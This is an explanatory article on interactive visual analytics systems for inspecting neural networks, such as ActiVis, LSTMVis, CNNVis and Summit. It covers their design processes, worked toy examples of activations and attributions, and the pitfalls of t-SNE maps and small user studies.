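# Visual analytics systems for deep learning: how they work, how they were designed and who used them

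## Visual analytics and the parts of a neural network it displays

Visual analytics systems for deep learning are interactive programs that show what happens inside a neural network as it processes data. Users can inspect the network's internal values, compare them across inputs, and trace a wrong answer to the part of the network where it arose. Visualization researchers have been building these systems since about 2016. The best known include ActiVis, from Facebook; LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis, for networks that process text; Summit, for image classifiers; and Google's Language Interpretability Tool.

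Engineers need visual analytics systems because of how neural networks are made. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's answers fit a large set of examples. The engineer therefore knows every operation in the network but not what it has learned. Garcia, Telea and colleagues (2018), in *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering*, point out that designers can judge the joint effect of tens or hundreds of layers only by measuring the finished network from end to end. A test score of 88% shows the engineer that 12% of the answers are wrong, but not why. Engineers usually respond by changing something and training again, which can take days or even weeks for one large network, according to Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better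 Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### From static pictures to interactive analysis

The term "visual analytics" is older than its use on neural networks. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up a centre for the subject in 2004, under the leadership of the US Department of Homeland Security (Wong, Rose and colleagues, *Walking the Path*). A year later, a panel led by the centre published a research agenda that defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". *Visual Analytics* (Keim, Andrienko and colleagues, 2008) gives a more specific definition, in which automated analysis is combined with interactive visualization to help people understand very large and complex data and make decisions based on it. Under this definition, an interactive chart counts as visual analytics only if it is combined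 with automated analysis that a person steers.

One of their examples, which doesn't involve neural networks, shows the division of labour clearly. A raw plot of many GPS records from moving people or vehicles is too cluttered to read. The analyst therefore runs a database query to extract the places where the people or vehicles stopped, then a clustering algorithm to group the stops into frequently visited places. A map shows these places, and histograms beside it show the hours and weekdays of the stops. The analyst uses the map and histograms together to work out the role of each place.

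Many designers cite a general rule for information displays from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." The overview shows all the data coarsely. The user then zooms and filters to narrow it down, and points at an item to see details such as an exact value or the full text of a sentence. Keim and colleagues added "Analyze first" to the start of the rule, because a very large dataset has no readable overview until an algorithm has condensed it. This applies to a trained network with millions of weights.

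Machine-learning researchers had also made pictures of networks, but many of these were static. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a classification. Whoever makes a static figure has already chosen the input, the layer and the summary. In an interactive system, the user makes those choices and can change them after seeing the result. Much of this interaction relies on coordinated views, which are displays of the same data linked so that a selection in one changes the others. For example, when someone circles a clump of points in a scatter plot, the matching sentences are highlighted in a list next to it. But every representation favours one interpretation over others, as Keim and colleagues warn, and users can easily keep circling clumps until one looks meaningful.

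The people who build these systems publish mainly through IEEE VIS, a yearly conference. According to its own history, IEEE VIS began in 1990 and later gained two sister meetings, InfoVis for information visualization in 1995 and VAST for visual analytics in 2005. The three became a single conference in 2021. Most of their papers appear in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* (TVCG). EuroVis is the European counterpart. The usual publication in this field is the system paper, which describes a group of users and their needs, presents one program built for them, and reports what a few people found with it. Liu and colleagues, for instance, list "a visual analytics system" as their first contribution, ahead of the new layout techniques it uses.

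### A sentence classifier with three neurons

Nearly all of these systems draw the same few quantities, and a network small enough to compute by hand has most of them. Suppose it sorts questions into those that ask for a number and those that ask for a description. Its input is a list of ones and zeros that records which words of a small vocabulary occur in the question. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum $x$ through an activation function. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

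$$f(x) = \max(0, x)$$

A neuron's output is called its activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a layer between the network's input and output is called a hidden layer.

The hidden layer here has three neurons. Neuron A has weight 1 for "how" and 2 for "many". Neuron B has weight 1 for "what", 1 for "is" and −1 for "how". Neuron C has weight 1 for "height". All other weights are zero. The output layer uses A + C as the score for "number" and B as the score for "description", and the network chooses the label with the higher score.

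| Question | A | B | C | Number score | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many moons has Mars? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| What is irony? | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| What is the height of Everest? | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| How high is Everest? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network gets "What is the height of Everest?" wrong. In this literature, each question is an instance, and a group chosen by a rule, such as all questions that begin with "What is", is a subset. Columns A to C form an activation matrix, which real systems usually draw as a grid of shaded cells. A subset can have its own row of averages, which for "What is" would be 0, 2 and 0.5.

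An attribution is a score for how much an input or an internal unit contributed to an output. For the height question, "description" scores one point higher than "number". The words "what" and "is" each add a point to that lead and "height" takes one away, so their attributions are +1, +1 and −1. These add up exactly to the lead only because no ReLU clips a value for this question. In a deep network, many non-linear steps lie between word and score, so attribution methods have to approximate.

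A more direct check is to change the input or the network's internals and look at the result. A changed input is called a counterfactual. "How high is Everest?" is one, and the network classifies it correctly. A change to the internals is called an intervention. Holding neuron B at zero changes the scores for the height question to 1 and 0, which gives the right answer. But the same intervention leaves the scores for "What is irony?" tied at zero, so removing B does not simply fix the network.

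The three activations can also serve as the coordinates of a point. The height question then lies at a distance of 1 from the question about irony and about 3.7 from the one about Mars, among neighbours of the wrong class. A real layer may have thousands of neurons, and a projection maps the resulting points into two or three dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points spread out most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours close. All three methods distort some distances. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used projections to display relations among the inputs and among the neurons.

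The toy network ignores word order. Real ones do not, and the later systems deal with three architectures that handle it differently:

- **Convolutional networks** slide one small set of weights along the sentence, or across an image, and compute an activation at every position. All the activations from one such set make up a channel. A set two words wide, run over the six words of the height question, gives a channel of five activations. Displays often reduce a channel to its average or its maximum and then treat it as a single neuron.
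- **Recurrent networks** process one word at a time and carry a vector forward, the hidden state, which they compute from the current word and the previous hidden state. Three neurons and six words give six hidden states of three numbers each. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps. LSTMVis also uses "hidden state" for a single number within the vector.
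- **Transformers**, the basis of today's large language models, use attention: weights by which the model draws on other positions while it processes one position. At "height" a transformer might give 0.7 to "Everest", 0.2 to "what" and 0.1 to "is", and mix the vectors from those positions in those proportions. The softmax function, $e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$, turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention weight records where information came from, which is not yet an attribution, since later steps may discard that information.

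### Early displays, 2005 to 2016

Visualization researchers were drawing networks not much larger than this one long before deep learning took off. In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) drew neurons as circles joined by lines, as others had done, but made the picture depend on the data. When a user clicked on a point in a scan of a head, the display changed to show how the network classified that point as brain or not brain. Thicker lines marked more important connections. Tzeng and Ma based the thickness on the product of the weights into and out of a hidden neuron, because a large weight in can be followed by a tiny weight out.

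For a whole group of points they adapted an attribution score that G. David Garson had published in 1991. The contribution of input $i$ to output $o$ through hidden neuron $j$ is the product of the two weights on that path, $c_{ijo} = w_{ij} w_{jo}$, and the input's share of that neuron is

$$r_{ijo} = \frac{|c_{ijo}|}{\sum_k |c_{kjo}|}$$

An input's relative importance is the sum of its shares over all hidden neurons, rescaled so that the values for all inputs total 1. The outgoing weight $w_{jo}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels, so a hidden neuron with almost no effect on the output counts as much as an influential one. The formula also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether an input pushed the score up or down.

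The display still helped Tzeng and Ma simplify a network that found boundaries in the scan. They removed four hidden neurons that it drew as small, which reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%. They also tried a spam filter with 82 input terms and 100 hidden neurons. The display drew the terms "free" and "need" large. It drew "http" smaller, even though the term occurred in almost all the spam, because ordinary mail contained it too. The display could have 8,200 lines between those two layers alone, and Tzeng and Ma acknowledged that it became cluttered. They therefore made a second display that left out the lines and sorted the terms by how often they appeared in spam.

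Ten years later such displays had moved into the web browser. Andrej Karpathy's website displayed the activations in each layer of a network, and Adam Harley's interactive prototype did the same for an input the user chose. TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool by Daniel Smilkov and colleagues at Google, lets users change the settings of a very small network by direct manipulation, without writing code, and see the effect. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) judged in *ACTIVIS*, their paper on Facebook's system, that none of these tools scaled to the large datasets or complex models common in industry.

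CNNVis, built by Liu and colleagues, was designed to handle large networks. It took a trained convolutional network for images, together with its training data, and condensed both before drawing them. First it merged neighbouring layers into groups. Then it computed each neuron's average activation on each class of image, which gave ten numbers per neuron if there were ten classes, and clustered neurons with similar numbers. Each cluster appeared as a rectangle packed with image patches that strongly activated its neurons, with larger patches for more important neurons. The user could switch the rectangle to an activation matrix with a row per neuron and a column per class.

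The first version drew every connection as a curve, and the experts who tried it complained of clutter. Standard bundling methods, which merge lines that run close together on the screen, reduced the clutter but did not help the analysis, because they did not group lines with similar weights. Liu and colleagues therefore bundled the connections by weight. They averaged the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately, since the two would cancel in a joint average. Then they searched for biclusters, sets of input and output clusters in which every input connects to every output with a similarly strong weight, and drew each bicluster as one bundle.

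The most persuasive CNNVis case study concerns a stalled training run. The expert saw in the display that the weights had almost stopped changing below the top two layers. He recoloured the lines by weight and found that most weights were negative. Then he opened the activation matrices and found whole clusters of neurons with zero activation on every class, with more of them in the higher layers. Negative weights on non-negative inputs had produced negative sums, which ReLU turned into zeros, and a neuron stuck at zero gets no updates. He added batch normalization, which rescales the values before each ReLU, and the network trained to an error of 9.43%. He said he had earlier given up on the problem after many attempts to debug it with printed output. This is one expert's account, and three of the paper's authors were among the six experts who helped design CNNVis. Nobody tested whether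 a colleague without the tool would have found the same fault.

Liu and colleagues designed CNNVis for networks with tens or hundreds of layers, but the networks in their published case studies had at most 20 convolutional layers and sorted small images into ten classes. CNNVis handled one snapshot of training at a time and excluded recurrent networks, whose feedback loops did not fit its graph. Kahng and colleagues noted that most visualization research on deep learning dealt with images rather than text. Tzeng and Ma's 2005 spam filter, which worked on words, was an exception.

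For the Facebook team, the most important thing missing was an easy way to compare examples. CNNVis averaged over classes, and users could not feed in their own inputs. In the toy network, the average over the three questions that ask for a number is about 1.3, 0.7 and 0.3, and those figures don't show that one of the three went wrong. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (2017), an overview of the field, divides network displays into network-based and point-based. Projections are point-based and keep individual examples separate. ReVACNN, another system for convolutional networks, offered a projection alongside a view of individual neurons, but the two worked independently. Kahng and colleagues observed that a user who found two interesting points on the map could not easily compare their activations neuron by neuron.

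## How a system is designed, from interviews to views

Kahng and colleagues designed their system with some of Facebook's engineers, which is how they knew that the engineers needed to compare examples. Many papers in this field describe a similar process. The researchers interview or work alongside people who train or use neural networks. They turn what they learn into a few goals and a longer list of tasks, then choose a way to draw the data for each task. They build a prototype, show it to users and revise it, often several times, before they evaluate the finished program.

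The hardest step is usually turning interviews into tasks. An engineer might complain that her model keeps mistaking questions about heights for requests for a description. Before drawing anything, the designer has to restate this complaint as an operation on data, such as comparing two rows of activations, and may pick the wrong operation.

### What a designer has to check

Munzner, in *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009), splits design into four levels. The decisions at each level are the starting point for the next. Applied to the question classifier with three neurons, the levels look like this:

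| Level | In the question classifier | What can go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain problem | Find out why height questions get the label "description" | Users don't have this problem | Interview and observe them; later, see whether they adopt the tool |
| Abstraction | Compare rows of numbers, one per question or group | The display shows the wrong thing | Watch users do their own work with the system |
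| Encoding and interaction | Shade a cell for each number; click a question to add its row | People can't read or operate the display | Argue from principles of perception; measure time and errors in a laboratory |
| Algorithm | Average the activations over each group | The program is too slow | Analyse the computation; measure time and memory |

A mistake at one level carries over to all the levels below it. If the engineer has no use for comparing questions, a fast and readable matrix won't help her. Munzner gives an example from the early web, when people complained of getting lost and designers responded by drawing the network of links between pages. Nobody needs a picture of that network to find a page, so even clever drawings only gave people more to think about.

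The model also explains why these systems are hard to evaluate. Most evidence about the upper levels arrives only after someone has built the whole system, and a bad result is ambiguous. An engineer who learns nothing from the matrix may have had no use for the comparison, or she may have found the shading illegible. Paper prototypes help because people can react to them before any code exists. Interviews come earlier still, but Munzner warns that asking people to introspect about their needs is "notoriously insufficient". She also calls adoption a weak signal, since many well-designed tools fail to catch on and some bad ones succeed. Adoption does, however, show what people do without a researcher prompting them.

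Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner's *Design Study Methodology* (2012) describes how to run the whole project, while the nested model concerns decisions. In a design study, visualization researchers analyse a real problem that experts in some field face, build a system for it, validate the design and reflect on what they learned. The study must involve real users and real data. The three researchers base their advice on 21 of their own design studies, at least three of which they count as failures.

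"Design Study Methodology" divides the work into nine stages: learn, winnow, cast, discover, design, implement, deploy, reflect and write. In the first three, the researchers learn the available visualization techniques, narrow the possible collaborations to the promising ones, and work out who will play which role. They also check whether they themselves are ready for the project. From "discover" to "deploy", the collaborators judge whether the analysis and the system are right. The researchers have to convince outsiders only in the last two stages. The stages overlap and researchers often return to earlier ones, but jumping ahead is the first of the 32 pitfalls the paper lists.

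Sedlmair and colleagues say a design study is the wrong choice when the task is precise and all the necessary information is already in the computer, because an algorithm may then be able to do the job without a person. A neural network's weights and activations are all in the computer, but "what has it learned?" is a vague question, and the knowledge of whether two phrases are grammatically alike may exist only in a linguist's head.

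### LSTMVis: three roles, five tasks and two rejected designs

To design *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) first met members of a natural language processing group and a computational biology group, and identified three user roles. An architect develops new kinds of network or adapts existing ones, and wants to know how the variants capture the features of a domain. A trainer, such as a bioinformatician, applies a known kind of network to a field they know well. An end user runs a finished network on new data and wants to find out what happened when the result is wrong.

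The designers say end users are the most common of the three user groups, but they designed for architects first, added trainers after feedback on the first prototype, and left end users for future work. This choice made the rest of the design possible, because the system displays raw hidden states, which make sense only to someone who already knows what a hidden state is.

The question they set out to answer was "What information does an RNN capture in its hidden feature-states?", where RNN stands for recurrent neural network. Discussions with deep learning experts produced three goals. Users should be able to form a hypothesis about what some hidden states capture (G1), refine or reject it (G2), and compare models and datasets (G3). From these goals the team derived five tasks:

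| Task | What the system should let users do | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | See the raw hidden states change from word to word | G1 |
| T2 | Filter the states by selecting words and setting a threshold | G1, G2 |
| T3 | Find other passages with a similar pattern of states | G2 |
| T4 | Line up annotations, such as parts of speech, with the matches | G2, G3 |
| T5 | Use the same interface with any recurrent network and text-like data | G3 |

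T1 to T4 (display, filter, search and align) are task abstractions in Munzner's sense. T5 is a software requirement that supports G3 only indirectly. Users can load many different models, but they have to compare them on their own or in discussion with others.

For T1, Strobelt and colleagues built and then rejected a heatmap, which was the obvious choice and common in earlier papers. Each row was a hidden state, each column was a word, and colour showed the value. They saw three problems with it. It scales badly, and one of the language models they later studied had 650 hidden states. It uses colour hue, which people read imprecisely, for the most important quantity on the screen. It also makes neighbouring rows look related, although their order has no meaning for the network.

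They replaced it with a parallel coordinates plot. Each word has a vertical axis, and each hidden state is a line that crosses every axis at the height of its value for that word. The plot shows values by position, which people read more precisely than colour, and a line's neighbours can change from one axis to the next.

In the first version of this plot, users selected hidden states by marking a range of values on the axes. Longer phrases required many fine adjustments, and users had to work with lines while thinking about text. The team therefore let users select the words instead. A user drags across a phrase and sets one threshold, and the program finds the hidden states that stay above it for the whole phrase.

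Strobelt and colleagues also tried to follow Shneiderman's advice to start with an overview. They tested projections and summary statistics of the hidden states, but these revealed few interpretable patterns in large datasets. LSTMVis therefore starts from a single phrase the user chooses. The team also tried thinning out the lines automatically, but stopped because the results lost their connection to the data and became harder to interpret. Without this thinning, the full plot becomes hard to read with more than 500 hidden states.

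In June 2016 the team put a complete prototype online so that strangers could try it before the paper appeared in a journal. Comments suggested that people did not understand some extra marks for states above the threshold, so the team removed those marks. Several users asked for rows of annotations under the text, and some of those who trained models wanted to see the network's top predictions for each word. A genomics researcher contacted the team after hearing of the release. His network read DNA one base at a time, from a dataset of 2.3 billion base pairs, and the display, designed for words, did not suit it. The team added zooming, axes that rescale automatically, and as many annotation rows as the user wants.

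About 5,600 people visited the site in the first week, but only about 10% of users tried the demo, and most of those kept to the datasets from the explanatory video. The requests that changed the design came from a few people who had their own models.

### ActiVis: why two versions failed

The ActiVis project began in April 2016 at Facebook, where Kahng was working. The team held participatory design sessions, in which future users help shape a system as well as answer questions about their work. More than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists from several teams took part. Facebook already had an internal platform, FBLearner Flow, that let staff train a model without writing code and see its accuracy, but it did not show what happened inside deep networks.

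In the sessions, some people followed single instances through a model, often taken from their own collections of test cases with known answers. This worked well for short texts but badly for articles described by many numbers, such as length and popularity, so people with that kind of data preferred to look at subsets, such as all articles on one topic.

Kahng and colleagues listed six challenges, two each for data, models and analysis. The data came in many formats and could run to billions of rows. The models were complex and varied greatly from team to team. In their analysis, people defined subsets in many ways and needed to see instances and subsets at the same time.

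They condensed the six challenges into three goals. Showing instances and subsets in one view (G1) addresses both challenges about analysis. It also eases those about data, because one row of averages can represent any number of examples in any format. Linking an overview of the network to the activations in a chosen part (G2) deals with complexity. Flexible, scalable software (G3) addresses the variety of models, as well as the size and formats of the data.

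Version 1 showed the neurons of all layers as columns. Each subset was a row of dots, shaded by average activation, while a single instance appeared as green shading behind the dots. The background could show only one instance at a time, so users could not compare two instances. Instances and subsets looked different, although both are rows of activations.

Version 2 solved the comparison problem by giving instances and subsets the same kind of row. But it still drew a block of the matrix for every operation in the network, and a complex model could have close to a hundred operations. The display became overwhelming, and some engineers doubted that it would work for other models. They were often interested in only a few places in the network. The team therefore moved the architecture into a separate graph, where users choose the part whose activations they want to see.

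Another change began when a researcher wanted to know more about each neuron than its average activation, so the team tried adding the variance and distribution of its activations. Other researchers objected that such summaries could mislead, because they describe neurons one at a time. If two neurons are each active for half of the questions, their averages and variances are the same whether they are active for the same half or for opposite halves. The team therefore added a t-SNE projection, which shows each instance as a dot and takes all the neurons into account at once.

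The team also learned from the sessions what it could leave out. Engineers cared mainly about a small number of representative examples, so ActiVis displays a sample of about 1,000 by default. They usually had their subsets ready in advance, so defining new ones instantly was a low priority. These choices suit people who know their data well, but someone with an unfamiliar dataset has no test cases or ready-made subsets. One engineer suggested that the system should propose interesting subsets itself, which the team left for later.

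After twelve months of revisions, three Facebook engineers and data scientists tried the latest version of ActiVis on their own models and data. Munzner asks for this kind of test at the abstraction level, because people doing their own work may find that the system doesn't help them. But each session lasted only 60 minutes, and the first 20 were spent on questions about the participant's usual work. Kahng and colleagues planned a longer study of how ActiVis affected work at Facebook.

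### Summit: needs taken from the literature

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) also lists challenges and goals but reports no interviews or design sessions. Its five challenges are explaining whole classes of images instead of single images, finding the influential connections in a network, turning both into readable pictures, letting people explore hundreds of classes, and serving people without powerful computers. The paper justifies these challenges with published research and the way convolutional networks compute.

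The goals are also worded differently from those of the other two systems. The goal that addresses the challenge of scale is to aggregate activations "by counting top activated channels". An engineer might well ask which features a network detects in pictures of wolves, but she would be unlikely to ask for a count of channels. The goal combines the domain problem, the abstraction and the algorithm in one sentence, so it's hard to judge whether another summary would have served her better.

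Summit's design draws indirectly on some contact with users, through ActiVis. Hohman and colleagues cite ActiVis when they argue that developers need to understand a model that performs badly to fix it, and Duen Horng Chau worked on both systems. Sedlmair and colleagues recommend such reuse because a careful description of a problem can also help later designers. But the Facebook staff in the ActiVis case studies worked on text, so their needs are weak evidence of what people who build image classifiers want.

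Sedlmair and colleagues would call Summit technique-driven research, which develops a new method without first documenting a user's need for it. They think the field benefits from both this and research that starts from a documented need. A technique can be tested without interviews. When Summit's display suggested that a network recognized a fish partly by the hands holding it, Hohman and colleagues checked the training images and found that most showed a person holding the fish. This supports what the display suggested about the network, but it doesn't show whether model builders need summaries of whole classes, and the team had only presented Summit to researchers in industry and government and discussed long-term studies with them.

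### When a few collaborators stand for all users

The discarded versions are the best evidence that working with users improves a design. Without the engineers' objections, ActiVis might have kept a display with a hundred blocks. But the same process led Strobelt and colleagues to drop projections from LSTMVis and Kahng and colleagues to add one to ActiVis. The tasks probably explain the difference. ActiVis shows a sample of examples with known classes, so users can see at a glance whether the classes separate. LSTMVis handles datasets that typically contain more than a million words, and its users don't yet know which grouping to look for. Neither team tried its design on the other's users, so neither result supports a general rule about projections.

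Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on visualization for machine learning, including those on all three systems. The studies that informed the designs had between 2 and 20 participants, and many papers gave no reason for choosing those experts. Strobelt and colleagues don't say how many people they met. Researchers who agree to such meetings may be unusually keen to look inside their models. If so, a system built around their wishes will suit them better than it suits their colleagues.

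The problem grows when the same experts later evaluate the system. Subramonyam and Hullman found several papers where this happened. These experts are likely to recognize their own requests in the system and, unlike newcomers, have had months to learn how it works.

Even with independent experts, one success shows only that a system can help. To show that it helps on average, researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with what experts achieve without it. Subramonyam and Hullman accept small, exploratory studies as a way to find new designs, but object to papers that draw general conclusions from them. They ask designers to report how long people took to learn a system, where they got confused, and how much searching it took to find the published examples.

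The user roles in LSTMVis are a small example of the same overreach. Strobelt and colleagues describe the roles of architect, trainer and end user as general to the whole neural network domain, based on meetings with two groups. After the release, a high-school student wrote to them about using LSTMVis to learn how recurrent networks work, which fits none of these roles.

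## Comparing activations across examples and groups: ActiVis

The finished version of ActiVis, which Kahng and colleagues published in 2017, fits on one browser page. A graph of the network runs across the top. Below it, a matrix and a t-SNE map show the activations of whichever part the user has clicked. A panel on the right separates the examples the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. The views are coordinated, so a user can select an example in one and inspect it in another.

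### From the graph to a row of neurons

The graph shows operations, such as convolutions, as dark rectangles and the arrays of numbers that pass between them as circles. TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, had popularized a more compact drawing that shows the arrays as lines between operations. Kahng and colleagues gave the arrays their own nodes because activations belong to the arrays, and users need something to click on. The graphs often have more than 100 nodes, so users can zoom and pan.

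Clicking a circle opens the activation matrix for that part of the network. Each column is a neuron, and each row is either one instance or the average of a subset. A darker dot means a stronger activation. ActiVis starts with one row per class. Users can add subsets by writing rules based on words in the text, a numerical feature (such as age over 20), the correct label or the network's output.

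Rows of dots are useful when there are several to compare. An engineer can learn almost nothing from a single row of 100 dots, because the neurons have no names and their order is arbitrary. To make comparison easier, the user can pick a class, such as questions about locations, and ActiVis sorts the columns by their average activation for that class. An instance that activates the same neurons as the class will then have its dark dots at the same end of the row as the class's.

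The panel of examples shows each instance as a small square. Squares with the same correct label are grouped together, with the network's correct predictions on the left and its errors on the right. The fill colour gives the correct label and the border colour gives the network's prediction, so a block of errors with matching borders means that the network repeatedly mistakes one class for another. Hovering over a square shows its text and temporarily adds a row to the matrix, and clicking keeps the row there.

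### Computing the averages

ActiVis computes all the subset rows with one matrix multiplication, $S^\top A$. Both matrices have a row for each instance. $S$ has a column for each subset, with a 1 wherever the instance belongs to the subset. $A$ has a column for each neuron and holds the activations.

The toy question classifier is small enough for us to do this by hand. We can use its four questions in their original order (Mars, irony, the height of Everest, how high Everest is) and two of its neurons, B and C. The first subset contains the questions whose answer is a number, and the second contains those that begin with "What is". The third question belongs to both.

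$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\\2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad S^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The product contains sums, so dividing each row by the size of its subset gives averages. Dividing the first row by 3 gives about 0.67 and 0.33 for the number questions, and dividing the second by 2 gives 2 and 0.5 for the "What is" questions.

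With $n$ instances, $k$ subsets and $m$ neurons, the multiplication takes about $n \times k \times m$ steps, but the result has only $k \times m$ entries, however large the dataset is. Kahng and colleagues report that the computation takes roughly as long as testing the model. They tried ActiVis on a dataset with 5 million training instances.

The price is that very different groups can produce the same row. Here are two groups of two questions, with the activations of two neurons for each question:

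| Group | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Q | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first and applies ReLU. It outputs zero for both questions in P, and 2 for the second question in Q. The network can therefore process the two groups differently even though ActiVis draws identical rows for them. With two questions per group, the user can add all four as separate rows and see the difference. With two million, the user can't add them all and needs the map to help find the difference.

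### Reading the t-SNE map

The map shows each instance as a dot coloured by its correct class. Hovering over a subset's row in the matrix highlights its dots, and clicking a dot adds that instance to the matrix.

To place the dots, t-SNE first turns the distances between instances into scores for how close a neighbour each instance is to every other:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

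Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between instances $i$ and $j$ in the original data. For each instance, t-SNE chooses a separate width $\sigma_i$ so that all instances have roughly the same number of close neighbours, which the user sets through a parameter called perplexity. The program then moves the dots around the plane until small moves no longer improve the match between these scores and similar scores computed from the map.

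Clusters on a t-SNE map tend to look equally large because the widths are adjustable. The width is greater in a sparse region, so instances that lie far apart still count as neighbours and end up close together. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE made them about the same size. *t-viSNE* (2020), which presents a tool for checking such maps, has a similar example with three clusters of different density. The tool uses colour to show the original density.

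Distances between clusters on a t-SNE map are unreliable too. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed this difference well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference well. They also ran t-SNE on 500 points of random noise, and at a perplexity of 2 the map showed clumps.

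Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that even a perfectly clustered map doesn't reveal how strongly the data are clustered. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the formula above multiplies every exponential, in the numerator and the denominator, by the same factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, if the squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, points in the other cluster are three times as far away as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 turns the squared distances into 1,001 and 1,009. Each point's neighbours stay in the same order, but points in the other cluster are now only 0.4% farther away than points in the same cluster. t-SNE can still produce exactly the same maps as before.

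ActiVis users can open several layers at once. In an example by Kahng and colleagues, the dots on the maps form clearer clusters from one layer to the next, up to the output. Users can't tell from the maps how much better the later layers separate the classes. To find out, they would have to measure the separation in the activations themselves, for instance by counting how often an instance's nearest neighbours share its class.

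Bergam and colleagues also prove that no t-SNE map can place one point far away from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend both methods for spotting outliers, partly because they worked better than alternatives such as PCA in a user study. They also consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but prefer PCA for judging distances, densities and how well classes separate. Of the 136 visual analytics papers they reviewed, 75 used t-SNE, and 44% gave no specific reason for their choice of projection.

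Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue for dropping these maps altogether. They see little value in them even for exploration, because it is unclear which properties of the data a map preserves. They compared t-SNE and UMAP with a method that forced biological data into the shape of an elephant, and the elephant-shaped map preserved distances about as well or better.

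Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that distance was the wrong thing to measure. They checked instead whether a cell's neighbours on the map were cells of the same type. This was true over 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, against less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. However, no method kept even 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours from the original data. Lause and colleagues conclude that a map is good for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in the original data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) take the same position in a review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, though Kobak is an author of both papers. They admit that a misleading picture is hard to disregard once someone has seen it.

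ActiVis is well suited to this use, since a user who notices an odd dot can see its real activations with one click. But this check only helps with patterns the user notices. If t-SNE has moved an outlier into the middle of a cluster, the user has no reason to click on it. Comparing long rows of dots by eye is also a fairly weak test. Google's Embedding Projector, an earlier tool for exploring projections, lets users search for similar instances, but Kahng and colleagues describe no such search in ActiVis.

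### The "What is" questions

Kahng and colleagues demonstrate the whole system through an invented user, Susan, who trains a convolutional network to sort questions into six classes. The questions come from a dataset in Li and Roth's *Learning Question Classifiers* (2002), which has 5,500 questions for training and 500 for testing.

Susan opens the last hidden layer, where the rows for the six classes look clearly different. However, the colours overlap on the t-SNE map, so she suspects that the network confuses some classes. This is a reasonable use of t-SNE. According to Jeon and colleagues, the method shows well how much classes mix, and when it errs, it usually exaggerates the distance between them. Overlapping colours are therefore better evidence that the network confuses classes than clear gaps would be that it doesn't.

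In the panel of examples, Susan sees many errors among the questions that ask for a number, and many of these have the border colour for "description". She adds two correctly classified and two misclassified questions to the matrix, and the rows of the correct pair look very different from those of the misclassified pair. When she reads the misclassified questions, she finds that they often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" This network therefore makes the same mistake as the toy classifier made with the height of Everest.

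Susan then creates a subset of all the "What is" questions. Its row has no visible pattern, and she concludes that the network may not have learned to distinguish the different kinds. She may be right, but the row is poor evidence because it shows averages. A network could separate the kinds perfectly, with activations of (2, 0) for every description question and (0, 2) for every number question. If there were equally many of each, the average would be (1, 1), which has no pattern. A better test would use two rows, one for the "What is" questions that ask for a number and one for those that ask for a description. ActiVis allows this because a rule can combine several properties.

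Susan finds the pattern by reading the errors. A plain list of misclassified questions, sorted by their opening words, would have shown her the same pattern without any activations. The matrix and the map can then help locate where in the network the two kinds of question get mixed up, but the story doesn't cover this step.

Some of the errors may come from the data rather than the network. Li and Roth point out that "What is the PH scale?" could ask for either a number or a definition, yet their annotators had to give each question a single label. "What is" is also a common way to ask for a definition, and 123 of the 500 test questions ask for one, so it makes sense for a network to associate those words with descriptions.

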